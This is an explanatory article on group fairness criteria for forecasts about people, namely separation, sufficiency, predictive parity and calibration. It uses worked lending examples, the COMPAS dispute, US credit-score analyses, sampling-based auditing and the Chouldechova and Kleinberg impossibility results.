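# Separation, sufficiency and predictive parity: three group fairness criteria and the role of the true outcome

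## Groups, forecasts, decisions and outcomes

Separation, sufficiency and predictive parity are statistical conditions for judging whether a forecast about people is fair between groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. Separation compares the groups' forecasts among people with the same outcome, while sufficiency compares the groups' outcomes among people with the same forecast. Predictive parity is the half of sufficiency that covers only people with a positive forecast. The conditions apply wherever an institution acts on such a forecast, as when a bank lends, a court detains or releases someone before trial, or a child welfare agency picks which calls to investigate. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), researchers in educational testing worked out similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and the machine learning community later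 rediscovered them.

Someone checking a lender's system usually starts by noticing that applicants from one group get worse forecasts than applicants from another. Whether this difference is unfair can depend on which applicants the checker compares. The checker can take everyone who would repay a loan and calculate the share in each group who had a favourable forecast, or take everyone with a favourable forecast and calculate the share in each group who would repay. The same forecasts can produce equal shares across groups in one comparison and unequal shares in the other.

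A public dispute of this kind arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes both sides. The news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants with no later arrest and found that the black defendants among them were twice as likely to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, looked at defendants with a high-risk label and found that about the same proportion had a later arrest, regardless of race. These findings do not contradict each other, because ProPublica and Northpointe calculated proportions of different sets of people.

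### The quantities involved

The symbol A stands for a person's group, and Y for the outcome being forecast. A forecast can be a score R, a number often between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning that a positive outcome is more likely. It can also be a yes/no forecast Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 or 0. Lenders commonly get Ŷ from R by choosing a cutoff t, so that Ŷ = 1 when R is above t and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

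The cutoff is partly a business choice. Barocas and colleagues, in a case study of American credit scores, suppose that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. A lender with those costs and accurate probabilities would break even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 6/7, about 86%, since the expected gain (6/7 × 1) then equals the expected loss (1/7 × 6). A lender that loses less on each default would set a lower cutoff. A finding about Ŷ therefore depends on both the score and the cutoff. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that a credit model can look more or less fair when the cutoff moves, even though every applicant's score stays the same.

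The decision D is what the institution then does to the person, with D = 1 for granting the loan and D = 0 for refusing it. The decision does not have to follow the forecast. A judge may release a defendant with a high risk score, and a loan officer may overrule the software.

Y is the target outcome, meaning the outcome under a stated decision. Here, it is whether the applicant would repay if the lender granted the loan. Refused applicants also have a target outcome, although nobody observes it. The lender's files hold only the recorded outcome, which may be missing or wrong. The classical set-up in the fairness literature ignores this gap. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on monitoring such systems while they run, describes that set-up as one where the bank, whatever it decides, learns whether the customer repays. Real lending does not work this way, but the assumption is useful for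 learning what the rates mean.

"Positive" means only that a variable equals 1, not that the outcome is good. In lending it is natural to let Y = 1 stand for repayment, while work on courts and child welfare often uses it for a new arrest or a new report of neglect. Some credit models also treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the errors. A creditworthy applicant whom the model marks as a bad risk is a false negative if 1 means repayment and a false positive if 1 means default. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion. It helps to check what each author counted as a 1 before comparing two published false positive rates.

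### The four-cell table

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. If granted a loan, 600 applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 2 would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose target outcome is positive, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. Ŷ = 1 means "forecast to repay", and for now the lender approves everyone with Ŷ = 1 and declines everyone else. Under one forecasting rule, group 1 divides as follows.

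| Group 1 | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Declined (Ŷ = 0) | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 480 approved applicants who would repay are true positives, and the 280 declined applicants who would not have repaid are true negatives. The 120 approved applicants who would not repay are false positives, and the 120 declined applicants who would have repaid are false negatives. Every rate the fairness criteria use is one of these cells divided by its row or column total.

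| Rate | Question about group 1 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, what share has a positive forecast? | 480 / 600 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would not repay, what share has a positive forecast? | 120 / 400 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | Of those with a positive forecast, what share would repay? | 480 / 600 = 80% |
| False omission rate | Of those with a negative forecast, what share would repay? | 120 / 400 = 30% |

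The true and false positive rates are each calculated within a single column, where the outcome is fixed. Subtracting them from 100% gives the false negative rate, 100% − 80% = 20%, and the true negative rate, 100% − 30% = 70%. Two groups with equal true positive rates therefore also have equal false negative rates, so a checker needs to compute only one of the two.

The positive predictive value and the false omission rate are computed along a row, where the forecast is fixed. Many authors report the negative predictive value (here 280 / 400 = 70%) instead of the false omission rate, and these two also sum to 100%.

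The table repeats 80% and 30% only because the lender approves 600 members of group 1, exactly as many as would repay, which makes the row and column totals match. Suppose the lender raises the cutoff and approves only 500 members of group 1, of whom 430 would repay. The lender now rejects more people who would have repaid, so the true positive rate drops to 430 / 600, about 72%, and the false omission rate rises to 170 / 500 = 34%. The positive predictive value rises to 430 / 500 = 86%, and the false positive rate falls to 70 / 400 = 17.5%.

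These rates describe the forecast, and they describe the decisions only if the lender follows it. Suppose a loan officer refuses 30 of the 480 creditworthy applicants whom the original rule would approve. The true positive rate of the forecast is still 80%, but the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan is 450 / 600 = 75%. If all such refusals fell on one group, checking only the forecast would miss them. Published work does not always distinguish forecasts from decisions. Mitchell and colleagues build their four-cell table from the decision and the outcome, while Barocas and colleagues use the forecast and the outcome.

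### Independence, with and without a condition

The formal criteria are statements about independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if they are independent within every subpopulation that shares a value of the third. "U is independent of V given W" is usually written U ⊥ V | W.

Savings accounts illustrate the difference. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of those who would repay have a savings account, as do 20% of those who would not repay. Among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group then doesn't help predict whether they have an account. Among all applicants it does, but only because the groups have different base rates. Group 1 has 420 account holders who would repay and 80 who would not, which together make up 50% of the group. Group 2 has 280 and 120, or 40%.

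Independence also depends on which variable we condition on. Having an account is independent of group given repayment. Among account holders, however, repayment does depend on group: 420 of the 500 in group 1 would repay (84%), compared with 280 of the 400 in group 2 (70%).

The simplest fairness criterion is independence, also called demographic parity. It requires the forecast to be independent of group, without conditioning on any other variable. If the forecast is yes/no and the lender follows it, this means equal approval rates across groups. With base rates of 60% and 40%, even a perfect forecast would violate independence.

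### What makes a criterion observational

A joint distribution lists how common each combination of values is. With two groups, two forecasts and two outcomes, there are eight combinations, and their shares add up to 100%. In the lending example, the four combinations for group 1 make up 24%, 6%, 6% and 14% of all 2,000 applicants, and group 2 makes up the other half. A fairness criterion is observational if we can tell from the joint distribution alone whether it holds. Barocas and colleagues point out that when all three variables are binary, checking such a criterion requires only those eight numbers. Independence, separation and sufficiency are all observational.

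Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the forecast, the group and the outcome. They count this as a practical strength. The formula behind a commercial score and the data used to build it are often secret, but an outsider who has the scores can still match them with groups and outcomes. A criterion that used more information would require assumptions about what particular features mean or cause, which they wanted to avoid.

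The drawback is that different histories can produce the same eight numbers. A gap in approval rates may come from a lender's hostility towards one group, or from wider social inequality that left the group with less money for repayments. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that have identical joint distributions but differ in what seems intuitively fair. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, used the same pair to prove a result about causes. Suppose we decide that group membership should affect a forecast only through certain legitimate variables. No observational criterion can determine in general whether it also affects the forecast by some other route, even if the joint distribution includes all the applicants' features.

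In graduate admissions at Berkeley, the university admitted a lower share of women than of men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. When department was held fixed, women did slightly better than men. Whether the choice of department excuses the overall gap depends on how that choice came about and whether it is an acceptable reason, which more admission counts would not show.

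An observational criterion may also be impossible to check with the data at hand. The sample must represent the population to which the forecast applies and include each person's forecast and group. Separation and sufficiency also require each person's outcome, which equal approval rates do not. Atif and Giudici note that lenders typically have no repayment outcomes for the applicants they rejected. Without those outcomes, the "declined" row of the table above could not be split by outcome.

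The precision of each estimated rate also depends on the number of people in its denominator. In a random sample of 100 members of group 1, about 60 would repay, so an estimated true positive rate of 80% is based on about 60 people and has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

For a declined applicant, "would repay if the lender granted the loan" is a counterfactual because it concerns a decision that the lender did not make. Statisticians write Y^d for the potential outcome under decision d, whatever the actual decision was. The target outcome in the lending example is Y^1, whether the applicant would repay if granted the loan. Every applicant has a Y^1, but the lender can observe it only for those it approves.

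In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) redefine the standard fairness measures using potential outcomes. Their main case is a child welfare hotline, where the relevant decision is usually not to investigate. The target outcome is Y^0, whether a family would come to the agency's attention again if nobody investigated. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) give the example of a school that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. If a student has a tutor and passes, the school records a success, but it doesn't know whether the student would have failed without the tutor. Mishler and colleagues call criteria that use the recorded outcome "observational" and the versions that use Y^0 "counterfactual".

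The word "counterfactual" has another use in the fairness literature. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a forecast counterfactually fair if its distribution for an individual would be the same had that individual belonged to a different group. Coston and colleagues note that group membership is the cause and the decision is the effect in this definition, whereas with potential outcomes such as Y^1, the decision is the cause and the effect is a later event, such as repayment.

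A title or abstract may not make clear which meaning of "counterfactual" applies. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) ask how a loan decision would change if the applicant's race were different. They also mention counterfactual equalized odds as another definition inspired by the counterfactual idea. That criterion is separation with a potential outcome in place of the recorded one, and it does not change the applicant's race.

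## Computing the three criteria when every outcome is known

Suppose for now that the lender knows the outcome of every applicant, including those it declined. A checker can then fill in all four cells of the table for each group and test each criterion by comparing one or two fractions between the groups.

### Definitions and names

Separation is the condition R ⊥ A | Y. In the lending example, the people who would repay must have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so must the people who would not repay. For a yes/no forecast Ŷ, the condition amounts to two equalities that must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

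- Equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)
- Equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Sufficiency is the condition Y ⊥ A | R. At any given score, the same share of people must repay in every group, so that someone who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about repayment from the applicant's group. For a yes/no forecast, this again gives two equalities:

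- Equal positive predictive values: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)
- Equal false omission rates: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = b)

Predictive parity requires only equal positive predictive values.

Researchers have given these conditions many names.

| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | True and false positive rates | Equalized odds, error rate parity, conditional procedure accuracy, avoiding disparate mistreatment |
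| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | True positive rate parity |
| The other half of separation | False positive rates | Predictive equality |
| Sufficiency | Positive predictive values and false omission rates | Conditional use accuracy equality, overall predictive parity, matching conditional frequencies |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive values | Positive predictive parity, equal precision |
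| The other half of sufficiency | False omission rates | Negative predictive parity |

"Predictive equality" sounds like predictive parity but concerns false positive rates. Some authors also use "predictive parity" for the whole of sufficiency, and Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, record "overall predictive parity" as another name for it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, note that earlier authors used "calibration" both for sufficiency and for a stricter condition on scores. When an audit reports that a system "satisfies predictive parity", the formula, if given, shows which criterion it means.

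Barocas and colleagues describe an early criterion that T. Anne Cleary proposed for college entrance exams. An exam meets this criterion, a weaker version of sufficiency, if knowing a student's group does not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the exam score. Einhorn and Bass, also working on test fairness, considered equal positive predictive values across groups.

### Three rules for the lender

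The lender still has 1,000 applicants in each group, with base rates of 60% and 40%. The table below compares three forecasting rules. Its "Counts" column lists approved repayers, approved non-repayers, declined repayers and declined non-repayers, in that order.

| Rule | Group | Counts | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
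| S | 1 | 480 / 80 / 120 / 320 | 80% | 20% | 85.7% | 27.3% |
| S | 2 | 320 / 120 / 80 / 480 | 80% | 20% | 72.7% | 14.3% |
| P | 1 | 480 / 120 / 120 / 280 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| P | 2 | 320 / 80 / 80 / 520 | 80% | 13.3% | 80% | 13.3% |
| F | 1 | 480 / 120 / 120 / 280 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| F | 2 | 160 / 40 / 240 / 560 | 40% | 6.7% | 80% | 30% |

Rule S satisfies separation because, in either group, someone who would repay has an 80% chance of approval and someone who would not repay has a 20% chance. It violates predictive parity because about 27% of the people it approves in group 2 would not repay (120 of 440), compared with 14% in group 1 (80 of 560).

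Rule P satisfies predictive parity, since 80% of approved applicants in each group would repay. A checker who looked only at approved loans would find no difference in repayment rates. But among declined applicants, 30% of group 1 would have repaid, compared with 13.3% of group 2, so sufficiency fails. Rule P also satisfies equal opportunity, since it approves the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, but it fails separation because it approves different shares of those who would default.

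Rule F treats group 1 as rule P does but approves only 200 members of group 2. Now both the positive predictive values and the false omission rates match across the groups, so sufficiency holds. The true positive rates are 80% and 40%, so a creditworthy member of group 2 is half as likely to get a loan as a creditworthy member of group 1.

Once the lender fixes the two predictive rates, each group's base rate determines its approval rate, which is why group 2's approval rate is low. If the lender approves a share s of a group, and 80% of approved and 30% of declined members would repay, the group's base rate must equal 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s). A base rate of 60% gives s = 60%, and a base rate of 40% gives s = 20%.

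Equal overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these criteria. Rule S classifies 80% of applicants correctly in each group. Suppose the lender keeps rule S for group 1 but switches group 2 to a rule that produces 280 true positives, 80 false positives, 120 false negatives and 520 true negatives. The new rule still classifies 800 of the 1,000 people in group 2 correctly, but it lowers their true positive rate to 70% and their false positive rate to 13.3%.

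Many forecasts have more than two possible values, such as credit tiers. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends predictive parity to these forecasts. Its condition is that, for every class k, the share of people forecast to be in class k who are actually in it, P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = a), is equal across groups. For a yes/no forecast, this condition covers both Ŷ = 1 and Ŷ = 0, so it is equivalent to full sufficiency. Rule P does not meet it, even though it satisfies the usual definition of predictive parity.

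With three or more classes, the new condition is weaker than sufficiency because it does not restrict how wrong forecasts divide among the other classes. Suppose a lender forecasts whether people will repay on time, repay late or default, and in each group 80% of those forecast to repay on time do so. The other 20% might all repay late in one group and all default in the other.

### Calibration and its link to sufficiency

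A score is calibrated if, for every value r, a share r of the people with score r have a positive outcome. For example, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 would repay. Calibration by group requires this within each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

A score can be calibrated across all applicants without being calibrated within each group. If the lender gave everyone a score of 0.5, the score would be calibrated overall, because 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants would repay. It would not be calibrated within either group, because 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay.

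Calibration by group implies sufficiency. If P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) equals r in every group, then it does not depend on the group. Since Y can only be 1 or 0, the probability that Y = 0 is 1 − r in every group. The outcome is therefore independent of group given the score.

The converse may require relabelling the scores, because a score can satisfy sufficiency without being a probability. Suppose a credit bureau issues scores of 700, 600 and 500, and in both groups, 90%, 50% and 10% of the people with these scores repay, respectively. These scores satisfy sufficiency, but they are not repayment rates. Replacing 700 with 0.9, 600 with 0.5 and 500 with 0.1 makes them calibrated by group.

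Let ℓ(r) be the share of people with score r who have a positive outcome. Under sufficiency, this share is the same in every group, so we can replace each score r with ℓ(r) for everyone. People whose new score is v may have had different old scores, but at each of those old scores, a share v of each group had a positive outcome. The share is still v in each group when these people are pooled, so the new score is calibrated by group. Barocas and colleagues conclude that sufficiency and calibration by group are essentially equivalent.

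A score can have both properties and still be nearly useless. Suppose the lender gives every member of group 1 a score of 0.6 and every member of group 2 a score of 0.4. The score is calibrated by group but does not distinguish between members of the same group. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender would approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

### What a cutoff does to a calibrated score

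A score can satisfy sufficiency even if the yes/no forecasts that a lender makes from it do not. Suppose a score has three values, is calibrated in both groups, and fits their base rates of 60% and 40%.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: would repay | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 350 | 175 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 450 | 45 |

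With a cutoff of 0.4, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9 or 0.5. In group 1, 575 of the 750 approved applicants would repay (76.7%), compared with 355 of 550 (64.5%) in group 2. Predictive parity therefore fails, even though applicants with the same score would repay at the same rate in both groups.

The positive predictive value of a calibrated score is the average score of the people above the cutoff. Group 1's approved applicants mostly score 0.9 and group 2's mostly score 0.5, so their positive predictive values differ. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 leaves only people who score 0.9 above it, and the positive predictive value is then 90% in both groups. The false omission rates now differ slightly, at 30% and 27.5%, because the declined applicants have a mixture of scores.

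Part of the literature's confusion about calibration comes from this step. Barocas and colleagues say that calibration by group implies sufficiency, by which they mean sufficiency of the score. Baumann and colleagues say that it need not, but they mean sufficiency of the yes/no decision.

If a score satisfies separation, decisions made by applying the same cutoff to both groups also satisfy it. When repayers in both groups have the same distribution of scores, the same share of them scores above any cutoff, and the same is true of non-repayers.

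A lender could restore predictive parity by approving fewer members of group 2. If it approved the 200 who score 0.9 but only 100 of the 350 who score 0.5, then 230 of the 300 approved would repay, which matches group 1's 76.7%. With finer scores, a higher cutoff for group 2 would do the same.

Separate cutoffs for each group are not always the most accurate or profitable way to reach predictive parity. Suppose 90% of one group would repay, but only 75% of the people a lender would normally approve in another group would. A cutoff removes the people least likely to repay, so with an accurate score, any cutoff in the stronger group gives a positive predictive value of at least 90%. To equalise the values, the lender can be far stricter with the weaker group, or it can lower the stronger group's value by rejecting that group's best applicants. Baumann and colleagues show that the second option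 can be more profitable.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a check for this problem. They compare the lowest positive predictive value that any group would have under the ordinary best cutoff with the highest base rate of any group. If the first is at least as large as the second, the best rule that satisfies predictive parity uses a cutoff in each group, so it always selects a group's more qualified members first. The three-score example passes because its lowest predictive value, 64.5%, exceeds its highest base rate, 60%. When the check fails, they recommend considering another fairness criterion.

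Full sufficiency is harder still to impose on decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that the most profitable rule satisfying it generally requires more than a simple cutoff, and that in all groups but one, this rule rejects some people while accepting others who are less likely to repay.

### Why ordinary learning tends to produce sufficiency

Developers usually train a forecasting model to minimize its average error on past data, with no fairness condition. Liu and colleagues proved that such a model nearly satisfies sufficiency if its forecasts are close enough to the best possible ones.

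The benchmark is the score P(Y = 1 | X, A), the probability of a positive outcome given a person's features X and group A. This score is calibrated by group. People in group 1 who score 0.7 may have different features, but 70% of those with any given set of features would repay, so 70% of them would repay overall.

Liu and colleagues use the "sufficiency gap" to measure how far a score is from sufficiency. For each person, they compare the rate of positive outcomes among everyone with the same score with the rate among members of the person's group with that score. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two rates. If we treat the yes/no forecasts above as scores, the gap is 6.4 percentage points for rule S, 4 for rule P and zero for rule F.

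The theorem bounds this gap by the score's excess risk, which is its average loss minus the benchmark's average loss. When the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome,

sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk).

An excess risk of 0.0001 limits the gap to at most 4 percentage points. The same bound applies to the calibration gap, the average difference between a person's score and the actual rate in their group at that score. For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the bound is 2 × √(excess risk / p). At the same excess risk, a group with 1% of the population could have a gap of up to 20 points. A model can therefore be close to sufficiency on average and still be poorly calibrated for a small minority.

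Low excess risk requires a model flexible enough to represent the real pattern, enough training data and, if group helps to predict the outcome, features that indicate a person's group well. The last condition explains why leaving group out of the data often changes little. Postcode, income and account history together may reveal it almost as well as recording it directly.

If the features reveal nothing about group, sufficiency can fail badly. Suppose the lender's features are useless and its model gives everyone a score of 0.5. The benchmark, which uses each person's group, would give one group 0.6 and the other 0.4. The excess risk is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, and the sufficiency gap is 10 points. The theorem allows a gap of up to 40 points, so its guarantee is rather loose here.

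Liu and colleagues tested the result on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model could use gender and race, the share of high earners at each score level was similar across groups. Without the group variable, calibration was only slightly worse. Barocas and colleagues also found that an off-the-shelf model of income in California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

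In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the sufficiency gap shrank as the training set grew, but the separation gap, which is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome, did not. The calibrated score in the three-score example also has a separation gap, since repayers have an average score of 0.78 in group 1 and 0.64 in group 2.

These results limit what a lender can claim from passing a sufficiency test, since the lender may have passed just by training an ordinary model well. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a suitable fairness standard only where we would expect unconstrained machine learning, given enough data, to be fair.

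### Adjusting a score to reach separation

Ordinary training does not produce separation, so a lender that wants it has to intervene. Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the trained score as it is and changing how the lender turns it into a yes/no forecast, an approach called post-processing. The lender needs data on scores, groups and outcomes to set up the new rule, but only the score and group to apply it to a new applicant.

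The method starts from the ROC curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each cutoff. A cutoff high enough to approve nobody gives the point (0, 0), and one low enough to approve everyone gives (1, 1). A better score has a curve closer to the top left corner, where the lender would approve every repayer and no one else.

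Hardt and colleagues plot true positive rate against false positive rate, with a separate curve for each group. Separation requires both groups to have the same two rates, and with a single cutoff they usually don't. In the three-score example, approving only the people who score 0.9 gives group 1 a false positive rate of 12.5% and a true positive rate of 75%, while group 2's rates are 3.3% and 45%. Using a different cutoff for each group satisfies separation only if the curves meet at a point that the available cutoffs can reach.

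A lender can reach more points by randomising. If it approves everyone who scores 0.9 and holds a lottery among those who score 0.5, it can reach any point on the straight line between the points for two neighbouring cutoffs. Lotteries can also take a group to points below its curve. For example, approving a random half of all applicants gives true and false positive rates of 50% each. A group can therefore reach any point between its own curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The points that all groups can reach form the common region, and the lender picks the point in that region with the lowest expected cost.

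In the three-score example, the two curves cross at a false positive rate of 32% and a true positive rate of 88%. To reach this point, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9. Among those who score 0.5, it approves a random 156 of the 250 members of group 1 and a random 344 of the 350 members of group 2. On average, it then approves 528 of 600 repayers in group 1 and 352 of 400 in group 2, which is 88% of each. It also approves 128 of 400 non-repayers in group 1 and 192 of 600 in group 2, which is 32% of each.

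Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. The two groups can be at different points on the graph as long as both points are at the same height. If the score varies continuously, a separate cutoff for each group is enough to achieve this without randomizing any decisions.

Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible one, post-processing it gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that satisfies separation, including rules that use all the applicants' features. If the score is only close to the best, the adjusted rule is also close to the best. If the score is poor, the lender may do better by collecting more informative data.

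The method has two drawbacks that applicants would notice. It uses group membership openly, which Barocas and colleagues describe as a common objection, and it can give different answers to two people with the same score in the same group. Where one group's curve lies below the other's, the lender also has to forecast as badly for everyone as it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this, because the lender loses money from its poor forecasts about that group and so has a reason to improve them.

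### Credit scores in the United States

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to 2003 credit scores from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). They describe a sample of 301,536 scores. Barocas and colleagues, who use the same source, count 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. A positive outcome here means the person had no serious delinquency on any account during the follow-up period.

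At a given score, the share of people without a default was fairly similar in all four groups. Barocas and colleagues conclude that relabelling the scores would make them roughly calibrated by group. The ROC curves were less alike, and the score separated defaulters from non-defaulters more accurately among white people than among black people.

A lender that applied one cutoff to everyone would thus come close to sufficiency at the level of the score but would violate separation. Hardt and colleagues found that black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. When Barocas and colleagues used the most profitable cutoff for each group, based on their six-to-one ratio of losses to gains, the share of non-defaulters who would get a loan was about twice as high in the Asian group as in the black group. When approval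 rates were equal across groups, black defaulters were more than three times as likely to get a loan as Asian defaulters.

Hardt and colleagues also estimated how much profit a lender would lose under each rule, compared with using the best separate cutoff for each group. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
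| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

These percentages depend on the assumed costs and on this particular score. Both teams had only summary statistics, so neither could retrain the score with a fairness criterion in mind. Barocas and colleagues warn that the analysis may therefore understate the profit a lender could make under each criterion.

### Sampling error and tolerances

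The calculations so far treat the counts as exact. In practice, the counts come from a sample, and two groups with identical rates in the population will almost never have identical rates in a sample. A small observed gap may be due to chance, and a real gap may not appear in the sample.

*fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents software that adds a confidence interval to each gap. The software uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the gap each time to see how much it varies. The paper's worked example uses hospital records of 1,776 patients with respiratory failure. It trains a model on 700 of them to predict death within 28 days and tests it on the rest.

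The positive predictive value was 62% for women and 66% for men. The difference of −4 percentage points had a 95% interval from −21 to 13, so the data are compatible with both perfect predictive parity and a serious violation. The interval is wide because the positive predictive value is calculated only from patients the model predicted would die, who made up just 17% of women and 8% of men. The difference in false negative rates was clearer, as the model missed 38% of deaths among women and 62% among men, with an interval for the difference from −39 to −9 points.

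Small cells become more common when a checker combines characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a sample of 2,000 people would average 50 per subgroup. Only some of those 50 would repay, and fewer still would repay after a negative forecast. Grazioso and colleagues summarise such comparisons with the largest difference between any two groups. This highlights the worst case, but with many small groups the largest difference will often be large by chance.

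Exact equality is also an odd thing to test for, because with enough data a test will detect a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, which may not matter to anyone. Practitioners therefore often set a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept. They have to choose its size on legal or ethical grounds, since it cannot be determined from the data.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish two purposes for testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance. A regulator who wants to certify a violation needs protection against false accusations, so their certification test limits the probability of declaring a violation, in large samples, to a chosen level such as 5% whenever the true gap is within the tolerance. A company that screens its own system for early signs of trouble may worry more about missing a violation. Their screening tests detect smaller excesses over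 the tolerance but give more false alarms when the true gap equals the tolerance.

For certification, Tang and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that the true gap probably exceeds. If the bound is above the tolerance, the checker can certify a violation. If it is above zero but below the tolerance, the data are evidence of a gap but do not show that it exceeds the tolerance. If the bound is zero, the data do not establish a gap in the direction tested.

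Whether the checker can certify a violation depends heavily on sample size. Under Rule S, the two groups' positive predictive values differ by 13 points. If the 1,000 applicants in each group are a random sample, a standard normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of 8.7 points on that difference. The checker can then certify a violation at a tolerance of 5 points but not at 10, even though the estimate is above 10. With only 100 applicants in each group and the same proportions, the lower bound falls to zero, and the checker could not certify a violation at any tolerance.

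A lender with few applicants can therefore avoid certification just because it has too little data. To show that a gap is acceptably small, the checker needs an upper confidence bound below the tolerance. For rule S with 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% upper bound is about 17 points, so the data support a claim of compliance only if the tolerance is larger than that.

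## Choosing between criteria that conflict

Rule S gave both groups the same error rates but different predictive values, and rule F did the reverse. As long as 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, any forecast that makes mistakes violates separation or sufficiency, so someone has to decide which violation matters more.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. True positives then make up a share TPR × p of the group, and false positives a share FPR × (1 − p). Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

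PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

The effect of the base rate is easier to see in odds, which divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. A base rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. In odds, the formula becomes

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

Under rule S, the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, so a positive forecast multiplies the odds of repayment by 4. This raises the odds from 1.5 to 6 in Group 1, for a PPV of 85.7%, and from 0.67 to 2.67 in Group 2, for a PPV of 72.7%. A positive forecast is equally informative about both groups, but their PPVs differ because their initial odds of repayment differ.

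A negative forecast multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), which is 0.25 under rule S. This gives the false omission rates of 27.3% and 14.3%.

Separation and predictive parity can coexist if there are no false positives. Suppose a cautious lender approves half of the repayers in each group and no one else. Both groups have a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of zero and a PPV of 100%. But 300 of the 700 people declined in group 1 would have repaid (43%), compared with 200 of the 800 declined in group 2 (25%), so sufficiency fails. To satisfy all three criteria with no false positives, the lender would have to approve every repayer, which would make the forecast perfect.

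### What Chouldechova and Kleinberg proved

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from predictive parity. With FNR for the false negative rate, she rearranges the formula as

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, and that PPV is below 100%, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A developer can keep any two of these three rates equal across the groups and let the third differ. Rule P, for example, lets the false positive rate differ.

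Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study scores instead of yes/no forecasts. They require a score to be calibrated within each group and to meet two "balance" conditions: people with a positive outcome must have the same average score in each group, and so must people with a negative outcome. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the forecast is perfect.

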